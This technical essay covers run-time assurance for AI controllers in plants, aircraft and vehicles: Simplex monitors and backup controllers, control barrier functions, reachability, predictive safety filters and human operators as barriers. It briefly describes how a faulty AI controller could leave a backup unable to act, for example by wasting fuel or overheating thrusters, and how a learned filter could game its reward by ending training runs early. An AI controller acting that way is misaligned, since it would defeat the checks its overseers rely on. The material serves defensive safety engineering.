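The backup controller had enough room because the monitor had checked every earlier command in the same way. If the spacecraft starts in a state from which the backup can recover, and the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state, then the backup can always recover, whatever the AI controller commands.

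However, this holds only if the monitor's model is accurate. If the thruster has lost 5 per cent of its force, the spacecraft needs 50.5 m to stop from 0.98 m/s but has only 49.015 m. Designers therefore make the monitor intervene earlier than the ideal calculation requires.

Backup controllers also need a rule for handing control back. With an unlatched switch, the AI controller regains control as soon as the equipment is back within the safe limits. If the AI controller keeps pushing towards the limit, control may jump back and forth, which can wear out the actuators. A latched switch keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person assessing the problem. An unlatched switch interrupts the AI controller less, but a faulty AI controller can cause problems again each time it regains control. If nobody knows why the backup controller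 took over on a drilling rig, it seems wise to leave the AI controller off until somebody finds out.

### Adding AI to a plant that already has a controller

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025), Winther and Fredriksen of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) work out what must be proven about such an arrangement when a company adds AI to an existing plant. They propose keeping the old control logic as the backup controller. In every cycle, a monitor checks the equipment's state and selects whether the AI or the old logic will control the next cycle.

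They describe two architectures. In one, the plant also has an independent safety function, as nuclear power plants do. At the tank, the old level controller might take over at 9.2 m, and the trip would still close the shut-off valve at 9.70 m. If the monitor misses a problem, the trip interrupts a delivery but the tank does not overflow. The monitor and backup controller protect reliability. For safety, the company only has to show additionally that the AI and the monitor cannot affect the safety function. The AI can even keep learning during operation, since the safety argument does not depend on what it has learned.

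Winther and Fredriksen conclude that safety will be the same as before. This seems slightly too optimistic, because the tank will overflow more often if demands on its trip are more frequent. The monitor has to limit these demands, so it somewhat affects safety even in this architecture.

In the other architecture, there is no independent safety function, and the old control logic used to keep the process safe by itself. The monitor and the old logic must now do so together. Winther and Fredriksen say that the company has to substantiate three claims:

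1. The monitor can detect that the system is outside defined bounds and transfer control before the system enters an unsafe state.
2. The old control logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old control logic to fail in this task.

They prefer an independent safety function but consider the architecture without one viable in many situations. They think this depends mainly on whether the process changes slowly enough for the switch to the backup controller to happen in time. Equipment that cannot be stopped will often need this architecture, because a shutdown cannot serve as its safety function.

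### Can the monitor detect the danger in time?

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from the F-16 fighter, which has carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since autumn 2014. Auto GCAS is a run-time assurance system with a human pilot as the primary controller. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, Auto GCAS takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It releases control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

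In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and at about the third call Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been falling at more than 900 feet per second, so a recovery begun little more than three seconds later would have been too late.

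The designers could have made the automatic recovery system act earlier, but pilots would have disliked it. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot indicated that a single false activation would probably cause pilots to switch the system off. Interruptions do not annoy an AI controller, so its monitor could act earlier, but the company that owns the plant may object if early takeovers reduce production.

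Auto GCAS also has a fairly well-defined detection problem, because the terrain doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it. A drilling rig may have no automatic function that can detect every dynamic positioning failure. Markussen and colleagues point out that the operator must then recognise the problem and activate the independent control function by hand. The operator may also have to steer the rig manually, and Markussen and colleagues question whether this is possible under all operating conditions. In these cases, the first claim depends on the operator and possibly on the weather.

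### Can the backup controller avoid the unsafe state?

Years of good performance by a company's old control logic are limited evidence for the second claim, because the logic largely created the situations it handled. A positioning controller that has always kept a rig within 3 m of the well may never have had to recover one that was already 15 m away and moving fast. The monitor transfers control only when something has gone wrong, so the backup controller will mostly face the situations in which it has the least experience. Winther and Fredriksen therefore require the company to show that the old logic remains safe when it takes over only near an unsafe state.

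Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking a backup controller's plans during operation can replace verifying the controller in advance. As Hobbs and colleagues explain the general approach, the backup controller proposes a complete path to a safe state, and the monitor checks it. If the backup controller fails to find a new safe path, the equipment follows the last one that passed, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s although they occasionally issued unsafe commands. The proof relies on the monitor and its model of the aircraft being correct, rather than on the backup controller being correct.

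Backup controllers can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and about to enter forbidden airspace. If each danger has a separate backup controller, the switch may first activate the one that avoids the ground, and its recovery manoeuvre may take the aircraft into the forbidden airspace. An integrated controller could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more to develop.

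Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a combination of this kind on a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. This is a modified F-16 that can be flown by an AI pilot, although a human pilot flew it in these tests. Their system, Guardrails, blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the calculated safe region. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The aircraft made five flights in September 2024, covering 14 test points, and the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. Guardrails also kept the aircraft out of forbidden airspace when the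 pilot steered towards it.

The limit on g-forces held less well. Guardrails limited the commanded force to 4 g, but the measured force sometimes exceeded this by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bounced up and down slightly near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and neglects wind, and Singletary and colleagues state that the safety guarantee depends on the model. One of them also runs a company that sells this kind of technology. Still, a pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a good stand-in for a badly behaved AI controller, so the tests are more relevant to AI than ordinary flights would be.

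### When the fallback causes the harm

A backup action that is safe in nearly every situation can still be wrong in a particular one. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

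Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to the investigation report, published in January 2024, the driving software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to move out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another accident, but it is only safe if nobody is under or beside the car. The software chose to pull over based on an incorrect assessment of the situation, and no independent check prevented the car from moving. The pullover was part of the automated driving system, not a Simplex backup, but a Simplex system could fail in the same way if its monitor and backup controller relied on the same incorrect assessment. *Synergistic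 Simplex* (2026) tries to address such problems by applying the architecture to perception, the part of the system that works out what is around the vehicle.

The designers of Auto GCAS addressed the risk of a harmful recovery from the start by requiring the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. This order, which Hobbs and colleagues note may seem strange for a collision avoidance system, led to a list of situations in which the automatic recovery must not start, including landing, aerial refuelling and flight at very low speed. The designer of any fallback needs a similar list. For a driverless car that has just hit something, the fallback must not move the car until it has ruled out a person underneath.

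### Can the AI or the monitor disable the backup?

The third claim fails most obviously if the AI controller and the backup controller share a computer and the computer crashes. But an AI controller can also leave the backup physically unable to work. In the spacecraft example, it could waste so much fuel on harmless manoeuvres that none was left for braking. Every command would pass a check of distance and speed alone. Hobbs and colleagues therefore include the remaining fuel among the safety limits in one of their examples. On a rig, the AI controller might similarly overheat the thrusters that the backup needs.

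The transfer itself can also cause trouble. Many conventional controllers add up past errors and correct more strongly the longer an error lasts. If the conventional controller keeps doing this while the AI controller is in charge, it adds up errors it cannot correct, and its first command after taking over may be far too strong. Engineers can prevent this, for example by continuously adjusting the idle controller to match the actual command, but they have to remember to do so when they add the AI.

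A faulty monitor can do damage even if the AI controller is working correctly. If the navigation system on an F-16 failed, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS checks its own inputs and does not start a recovery when a system it depends on has failed. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault is gone.

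Such faults have to be part of the hazard analysis because every protective system can introduce new hazards, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. A monitor that can take control of an aircraft needs to be analyzed for such faults too, particularly if it acts on one measurement.

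### Learned controllers in flight

In Auto GCAS and the Guardrails tests, run-time assurance supervised people. Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A in Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one team that trained a new type of neural network and used it in live autonomous flight within six months. Training for the programme could otherwise take years. The flights show that a learned model can control a full-size fighter, but not how well a backup controller would contain its mistakes. Conditions were also simpler than in real combat, without real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents.

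Other researchers have combined a learned controller with run-time assurance, but not on a full-size aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which a neural network flew a detailed model of the X-62A with run-time assurance. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used small drones to represent spacecraft. Neural networks controlled the drones, and run-time assurance limited their position and speed.

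These experiments support the use of Simplex with AI, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Fourteen successful test points, even with a pilot doing his best to break the limits, are too few to show that a backup will work 99 times out of 100. A company that wants to rely on a backup controller for a drilling rig would need evidence from many more takeovers, including some in bad weather and with damaged equipment.

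## Calculating the point at which a barrier must intervene

The spacecraft's monitor could calculate the last safe moment to intervene from a single formula, because the spacecraft moved in a straight line and could always brake equally hard. Most equipment is harder to predict, but control engineers have several general methods for calculating how late an intervention can come, and they use these methods to build safety filters. Like a Simplex switch, a safety filter sits between the AI controller and the actuators, but it usually changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of discarding it.

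### The safe set

A command can stay within every limit now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Suppose the tank's level is 9.9 m, the inlet is fully open and nobody is drawing liquid. Nothing has spilled yet, but if the AI controller's inlet valve takes 30 seconds to close, like the shut-off valve, the level will rise another 15 cm in that time. The tank will overflow even if the valve starts to close at once.

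Engineers therefore distinguish between states that are not yet harmful and states from which the equipment can keep avoiding harm. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) call the states that violate no limit the admissible set. The safe set lies inside it. From every state in the safe set, some available command keeps the equipment in the set, so it can stay there indefinitely. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call a set forward invariant if equipment that starts in it never leaves it.

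A "state" here means everything that affects what can happen next. For the tank, that includes both the level and how fast it is rising. At 9.9 m, the tank is in the safe set if its inlet is closed, but not if its inlet is fully open. It would be in the safe set in both cases if the valve could close instantly, because the gap between the two sets comes from the limits of the actuators.

The edge of the safe set is the last point at which a barrier can intervene successfully.

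### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function reduces the state to one number, *b*, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the tank, the obvious choice is the remaining height, *b* = 10 − *L*, where *L* is the level in metres.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in such a set if *b* is never falling at the moment it reaches zero. This is correct but not very practical, since it lets the level race towards the rim and then requires it to stop dead. Forbidding *b* to fall at all would be too strict, because the tank could never be filled. Ames and colleagues describe a condition between these extremes. In its simplest form, it is

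d*b*/d*t* ≥ −α*b*,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. In the worst case the two sides are equal, and the solution is *b*(*t*) = *b*(0) × e^(−α*t*), a curve that approaches zero and never gets there. Any series of commands that satisfies the inequality keeps *b* on or above this curve.

For the tank, d*b*/d*t* is minus the rate at which the level rises, so the condition becomes

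rate of rise ≤ α × (10 − *L*).

With α = 0.01 per second, the level may rise at up to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 m/s when it stands at 9.5 m. Over the tank's area of 50 m², this is a net inflow of up to 0.25 m³/s.

| Level | Permitted rise | Permitted net inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m | 0.010 m/s | 0.50 m³/s (the maximum) |
| 9.5 m | 0.005 m/s | 0.25 m³/s |
| 9.8 m | 0.002 m/s | 0.10 m³/s |
| 9.9 m | 0.001 m/s | 0.05 m³/s |

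Below 9.0 m, the formula permits more than the inlet can deliver, so the filter never intervenes there.

The filter then looks for the command closest to the AI controller's that meets the condition:

minimise (*u* − *u*(AI))², subject to d*b*/d*t* ≥ −α*b*,

where *u*(AI) is the AI controller's command and *u* is the command that goes to the valve. If the AI controller asks for 60 per cent at 9.5 m and nobody is drawing liquid, the inflow would be 0.3 m³/s, and the filter reduces the opening to 50 per cent. If customers are drawing 0.1 m³/s, the net inflow is only 0.2 m³/s and the command passes unchanged.

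With several actuators, the filter divides the correction among them. If two inlets feed the tank and the AI controller asks for 0.3 m³/s from one and 0.1 m³/s from the other, the total exceeds the limit by 0.15 m³/s, so the filter takes 0.075 m³/s off each. For many kinds of equipment, the condition is linear in the commands, so a computer can calculate the correction quickly in every control cycle. The Guardrails system that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A also uses control barrier functions.

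### What goes wrong when the valve is slow

These calculations assume that the inflow changes as soon as the command does. But a valve that takes 30 seconds to close can reduce the rate of rise by at most

*a* = 0.01 / 30 ≈ 0.00033 m/s²,

meaning by 0.00033 m/s every second. With α = 0.01, the filter starts to throttle the inlet at 9.0 m and reduces the rate of rise by at most 0.0001 m/s², so the valve can keep up. Now suppose the owner wants faster deliveries and raises α to 0.1. The filter permits full inflow up to 9.9 m and then orders a reduction three times as fast as the valve can manage. The tank overflows while the filter is issuing correct commands.

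The lower value of α can fail too. Suppose the level is 9.9 m, the inlet is fully open and customers are drawing 0.45 m³/s. The net inflow of 0.05 m³/s is just within the limit. Then the customers stop drawing water, and the level rises at 0.01 m/s.

In both cases *b* = 10 − *L* is still 0.1 m, which suggests that the tank is safe. A better barrier function also subtracts the height that the level gains while the valve closes. For a rate of rise *r*, this height is *r*²/(2*a*), by the same formula as the spacecraft's stopping distance. The new function is

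*b* = 10 − *L* − *r*²/(2*a*).

At *L* = 9.9 m and *r* = 0.01 m/s, the expression gives 10 − 9.9 − 0.15 = −0.05 m. The negative result means that overflow is already unavoidable and that the level would overshoot the rim by 5 cm. Because customers may stop drawing at any moment, the designer should calculate *r* from the inflow alone.

Ames and colleagues generalise this method. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre, such as closing the valve at full speed or braking hard. For each state, *b* is the smallest safety margin the equipment would have during that manoeuvre. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, this is a valid barrier function, and the manoeuvre is always a permitted command inside the safe set. If the designer picks a poor manoeuvre, the set is smaller than it could be, but it is still safe.

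Accounting for the valve also makes the filter less restrictive. Full inflow is safe up to 9.85 m if the valve then closes at full speed, so the level can rise from 9.0 m to the rim in 115 seconds. Under the original condition with α = 0.01, the level would have reached only 9.68 m by then and would take about 460 seconds to reach 9.99 m.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ignoring an actuator limit. They simulated an object with limited acceleration that had to stay within a fixed distance of a centre point, although the highest reward lay outside. They trained a controller behind a barrier function that left out the acceleration limit. The object stayed within bounds in 99.95 per cent of runs when the gain, which plays the same role as α, was 0.5, but in none when it was 3. With the cautious gain of 0.5, however, the controller earned less reward than one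 behind a correct barrier function.

### Calculating the largest safe set

The tank's stopping height fits in one line, but nobody can write down such a formula for a walking robot or a distillation column. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set numerically instead. It assigns each state a value *V*, the lowest peak harm that the best possible commands can still achieve from there. At the tank, harm can be the height of the level above the rim, *L* − 10, which is negative as long as the liquid is below it. The calculation runs as follows:

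1. Divide the possible levels and rates of rise into a grid, and give each grid point its present harm, *L* − 10, as a starting value.
2. For each grid point, use a model of the tank to predict where each possible command would lead one second later. Look up the values of those states and take the lowest.
3. Set the new value to this number or the present harm, whichever is greater.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values stop changing.

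Each repetition extends the calculation by one second. For a level of 9.9 m rising at 0.01 m/s, the value starts at −0.10 and reaches +0.05 once the calculation covers the 30 seconds that the valve needs. The states whose final value is zero or less form the largest possible safe set. For the tank, *V* is the negative of the improved barrier function.

During operation, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its value. If the value is zero or less, the AI controller's command goes through. If it is positive, the filter applies the command with the lowest value instead. The filter therefore doesn't restrict the AI controller until the last moment, when it switches abruptly to the safe command. A control barrier function, by contrast, slows the equipment gradually as it approaches the edge of the safe region.

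The calculation is difficult because each added variable multiplies the size of the grid. With 100 steps per variable, the tank's two variables need 10,000 grid points, but equipment with six variables needs a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six continuous variables. The crude distillation unit at Kawasaki has 24 key operating factors, so engineers cannot do a complete calculation for such a unit unless they can split it into small, nearly separate parts.

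### Planning a way out in every cycle

In every control cycle, a predictive safety filter searches for a plan that shows the equipment can still reach safety, rather than calculating the safe set in advance. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe the general method and apply it to a small drone. The filter uses a model to find a series of commands that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in a terminal set, a group of states in which a simple controller is known to keep the equipment safe indefinitely. Among the series that meet these conditions, it picks one whose first command is as close as possible to the AI controller's. It applies only that first command, then measures the state again and makes a new plan.

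For the tank, the terminal set could be all states in which the inlet is shut and the level is at or below the rim. Suppose the level is 9.84 m, the inlet is fully open and the AI controller commands it to stay open. After one second the level would be 9.85 m, and if the valve then closed at full speed, the liquid would stop exactly at the rim, so the filter accepts the command. A second later it rejects the same command, because the liquid would now stop a centimetre above the rim. As in Mehmood and colleagues' design, the filter can then fall back on the rest of its previous plan if it finds no new one.

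The plan has to cover a long enough period. If it covered only 20 seconds, a wide-open valve would not have time to close fully within it, so the filter would not let the inlet open more than about two-thirds, even if the tank were empty. The drone reacts much faster than a tank valve, and a 0.4-second plan was enough in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulations.

Some filters save computing time by checking a single backup manoeuvre, as the spacecraft's monitor does, instead of searching through many plans. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by the set of states in which each does not intervene, which is a sensible measure of how restrictive a filter is.

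| Method | How restrictive it is | Computing cost | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Depends on the choice of *b* and α | Low during operation, but finding a valid *b* can be hard | Equations for the effect of each command, including actuator limits |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | As little as possible, if the model is right | Enormous in advance, low during operation | A complete model with few variables |
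| Predictive safety filter | Depends on the length of the plan, the terminal set and the safety margins | High in every cycle, lower in advance | A model that predicts well over the whole plan, and a known terminal set |

For equipment with a simple stopping formula, a control barrier function is probably the best choice, since engineers can check it by hand. Winther and Fredriksen suggest such functions as evidence that a monitor can detect trouble in time and that the conventional controller can still avoid an unsafe state. They also point out a drawback of any method of checking the AI's commands, which is that the monitor will reject every command it cannot approve, even one better than anything the conventional controller would have produced.

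### Learned controllers with and without a filter

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not make an AI controller worse at its job in the long run. They consider a perfect filter, which uses the largest safe set and changes a command only if it would take the system outside that set. An AI controller that trains behind this filter can eventually perform as well as the best possible safe controller. The filter blocks only commands that no safe controller could use, so the AI controller can still learn the best safe behaviour.

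Real filters are imperfect. Oh and colleagues tested two of them on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without hitting anything. One filter used a neural network's estimate of *V*. It allowed some safety violations during training, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods. The other simulated each proposed command followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and accepted the command only if the car could stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. Both filtered controllers earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. But a car that can stop at any time is an easy case, and the filter's predictions could be far more accurate in simulation than on a road.

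Zhang and colleagues tested a filter on a harder problem, in which a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without any part of its body entering an area reserved for people. The filter is itself a neural network. A second network estimates the peak harm that would follow each command, and the filter learns to make the smallest change to the command that brings this estimate below zero. They compared it with a simple control barrier function that treats the robot as a disc moving at the commanded speed. The table gives their results over 4,096 runs.

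| Filter | Runs without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Simple barrier function, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Simple barrier function, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Simple barrier function, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The learned filter reduced the reward by less than 3 per cent and cut the number of runs with a violation from about 800 to 2. The simple function with a gain of 1 achieved almost the same reward, with 12 such runs, so the learned filter's advantage is smaller than the complexity of the method might suggest.

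The differences were larger when something pushed the robot at the start of each run. Without a filter, it stayed out of the protected area in only 21.5 per cent of runs, compared with 85.5 per cent with the learned filter. The reward fell by about a third, because the robot often gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. Zhang and colleagues counted a fall as safe because they were concerned with protecting people. In runs where every method failed, the learned filter reduced the average depth of intrusion from 25 cm to 15 cm. A strict filter cannot choose a command when it finds no safe one, whereas the learned filter picks the command with the least predicted harm.

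They also ran the controller on a real robot, with boxes in place of a person, but they report no failure rates for it.

Comparisons of safe reinforcement learning methods need some caution. Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies from the original code and found that some had given the safe method easier starting conditions or tuned it more carefully than its competitor. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

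### Training behind the filter

Engineers can add a filter to a finished AI controller or train the controller with the filter in place. A controller trained without the filter may repeatedly issue commands that the filter has to correct, causing the same back-and-forth as a switch without a latch. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of training with the filter in a simulation where a drone had to follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond its permitted area.

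A controller trained without the filter scored 222 points out of 250 when it could ignore the limits, but only 200 with the filter switched on. A controller trained behind the filter, with a penalty for each correction, scored 214 and flew more smoothly. The scores varied by about 15 points, so the gain is modest. The filter had a much clearer effect on safety during training, cutting the share of steps in which the drone broke a limit from 82.8 per cent to 0.22 per cent. This matters most if the training is done on real equipment. The filter also increased the computing time per training step from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds.

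But a controller trained with a filter may come to rely on it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the controller's score fell from 214 to 31. A controller trained with a penalty ten times as large scored about 211 with or without the filter, but it still broke the limits when the filter was off.

Hamilton and colleagues investigated this dependence more systematically by training 880 controllers, and found that controllers sometimes become dependent. In a simulated spacecraft docking task in two dimensions, controllers trained behind one type of filter succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts with the filter and 34 per cent without it. When training included a penalty for each intervention, the figures were 73 and 46 per cent. In three dimensions, the controllers trained with the penalty did equally well with and without the filter. Controllers also differed when only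 the random starting point of the training had changed, so engineers have to test the particular controller they intend to use.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats this relationship as an advantage and keeps the same filter in training and in operation, so that the controller learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. That is reasonable if the filter never fails. At the tank, a controller trained this way might rely on the filter to end every delivery, just as it might rely on the trip. If the filter's computer then crashed, the level would rise to the trip. The owner should also run the controller in a simulator with the filter off, and retrain it with a larger penalty if the level often reaches 9.70 m.

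### What the guarantees assume

As with the spacecraft's monitor and Guardrails, the proof depends on the model, so the designer must set limits on every possible error in the model. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the actuators can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

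At the tank, the designer can build these limits into the barrier function. With the sensor error of 0.05 m and the reaction time of 10 seconds from the trip calculation, and with *r* still calculated from the inflow alone, the function becomes

*b* = 10 − 0.05 − *L* − 10*r* − *r*²/(2*a*).

At full inflow, *b* reaches zero at 9.70 m, which is the fixed trip setting calculated earlier. That setting therefore comes from the same calculation, done only for the worst case. With the inlet only one-fifth open, *r* is 0.002 m/s and the limit rises to 9.92 m. A filter could use those extra 22 cm, but it would need a measurement of the inflow, and an error in that measurement could cause an overflow. This is hardly worth the trouble for a tank, but a single worst-case limit might rule out most useful operation of an aircraft or a robot, whose stopping distance varies greatly with speed.

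The guarantee depends on these error bounds being correct, and they are hard to set for real equipment. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared their model's predictions with the flight of a real drone. The worst error was 0.127 in the units of their model. They considered many of the large errors to be outliers and designed the filter for an error of 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. This choice is understandable, because a filter designed for the worst error would have been much more restrictive, but it means they had already observed errors larger than the proof allowed for. They also let the filter exceed its limits slightly, at a penalty, when it could not find a plan that met them all.

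Control barrier functions have some tolerance for such errors. Ames and colleagues show that the condition also works outside the safe set. When *b* is negative, the condition requires it to increase, so the filter steers the equipment back inside if a disturbance has pushed it out. This helps only if a suitable command exists. If the tank's safe set ended at 9.70 m and the level were 9.75 m, the condition would require the level to fall. The inlet valve cannot lower the level unless customers are drawing water, so without demand the optimisation would have no solution. The designer has to specify a fallback for this case, which at the tank is to close the valve completely.

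Robust filters plan for the worst combination of errors and disturbances within the stated bounds. Wider bounds shrink the safe set and leave the AI controller less room to improve on the conventional one. This trade-off is most severe for equipment that has to operate near its physical limits. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) used car racing as a test for this reason, noting that earlier demonstrations often involved small or nearly linear systems kept well away from their limits.

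Learned filters don't need equations and can handle many more variables, but they lack a formal proof of safety. Zhang and colleagues state that their filter has no formal safety guarantee. It is also sensitive to how it is trained. In their test with the simple moving object, the filter kept every run within bounds, but almost every run went out of bounds when they cut the weight on predicted harm to a quarter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that learns by trial and error from its own reward. The designers had to add rewards for staying in operation because the filter could otherwise learn to end a training run early to avoid later penalties. A mistake in the reward can therefore spoil the filter, just as it can spoil the AI controller.

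A learned filter can still serve as a first line of defence by reducing how often the equipment gets into dangerous situations. Oh and colleagues' second filter seems a better model for guaranteeing safety, because it checked its learned emergency manoeuvre in simulation before accepting a command. To use this on a real machine, engineers need a simulation accurate enough to trust and fast enough to finish within the control cycle.

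## Human operators as a barrier

Trips, backup controllers and safety filters act automatically only if a sensor or model detects the danger. Otherwise an operator has to recognise the problem and respond by hand. On a drilling rig, the operator may press a shutdown button or start an independent positioning system (manual activation), or take over steering from the AI controller (manual override).

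Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator Havtil, report that many experts and managers in the petroleum industry call their AI systems safe because a person can always detect a problem and step in. This claim makes the operator a barrier, so the company has to show that the operator will respond correctly and in time.

### Notice, diagnose, decide and act

Suppose the tank has no automatic trip, only a level alarm at 9.0 m with its own sensor and a button that closes the shut-off valve. At full inflow, the liquid overflows 100 seconds after it passes 9.0 m. By the figures from the trip calculation, the equipment's delays and the sensor error use up 30 of those seconds. In the remaining 70 seconds, the operator must:

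1. notice the alarm;
2. work out that the tank really is overfilling and that the alarm is not faulty;
3. decide to stop the delivery;
4. press the button.

Seventy seconds is a short time for an operator who was busy with another task. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos et al., 2025) cites research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they could take over. If the same were true at the tank, the operator would have 43 seconds left.

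A slower deviation leaves the operator more time but is harder to notice. At one-twentieth of the full inflow, the last metre takes 2,000 seconds to fill, and the operator has about 31 minutes to respond. That is plenty of time after an alarm, but an AI controller may not raise one in an unfamiliar situation. If the tank has no separate alarm either, the operator must notice the problem on the level display. At full inflow the level rises 60 cm a minute, which is obvious to anyone watching. At one-twentieth it rises 3 cm a minute, which looks like any other slow delivery, and it takes 100 seconds to rise by 5 cm, the amount by which the sensor may be wrong. According to Markussen and colleagues, small deviations can be hard to spot however much the operator knows.

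Diagnosis is also harder without an alarm, because nothing directs the operator to the fault. The operator sees a rising level and an inlet that is 5 per cent open, but the AI controller could be stocking up before a large withdrawal. An unusual command is weak evidence of a fault for an operator, as it is for an automatic monitor. Markussen and colleagues think a deep understanding of the process will usually help the operator far more than understanding the algorithm. At the tank, it helps to know that no customer is due to draw liquid and that a 5 per cent opening can fill the last metre in about half an hour.

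The decision to stop a delivery is harder because stopping costs money. The operator can follow a procedure after an alarm, but without an alarm has to interrupt a ship's unloading on a suspicion. Someone who has already done this twice and found nothing wrong may wait too long the third time.

Finally, the action has to work. An override button is useless if it depends on the same computer as the AI controller and that computer has crashed. When there is no simple shutdown, the operator must also take over a process that the AI controller has been running for hours. Markussen and colleagues warn that the workload can then be unreasonably high, because the operator must work out what state the process is in while trying to regain control of it.

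Markussen and colleagues say that a company will typically need a detailed risk analysis of the control function if no independent sensor can detect a dangerous condition. For each such condition, the analysis should identify what the operator could observe without an alarm and whether they would have enough time to act. Lootz and colleagues suggest that companies often neglect this work. In audits and meetings, they found that developers sometimes consulted users late, or mainly about normal operation, and seldom involved specialists in human performance. They do not say how many projects had these problems, and they also met developers who understood major accident risks well.

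### Why the operator's credit stops at a factor of 10

Engineers rate a barrier by its risk reduction factor, the number by which it divides the frequency of a harmful event. A trip that fails once in 100 demands has a factor of 100. According to Markussen and colleagues, the safety standards recommend a factor of no more than 10 for a barrier that a person has to activate, so a company should assume that the operator fails at least once in ten demands.

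Markussen and colleagues do not derive the number, but the four steps show why a higher one would be hard to defend. The operator has to get all of them right. If each step succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole response succeeds with probability

0.975⁴ ≈ 0.90,

which is a factor of about 10. A factor of 100 would require each step to succeed about 99.75 per cent of the time. It is very difficult to demonstrate this for a person. A technician can test a shut-off valve by closing it, and the valve behaves the same whether or not it is a test. An operator in an exercise usually knows that something is about to go wrong. Performance also varies with fatigue, stress and the number of other alarms.

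Engineers can often improve a technical barrier by duplicating it, but adding a second human operator may help much less. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in recruitment, describes a flight simulator study in which two-person crews were as likely as single pilots to trust automation too much. Participants in the same study who had learned about this tendency and been encouraged to check the system did better than those who had not.

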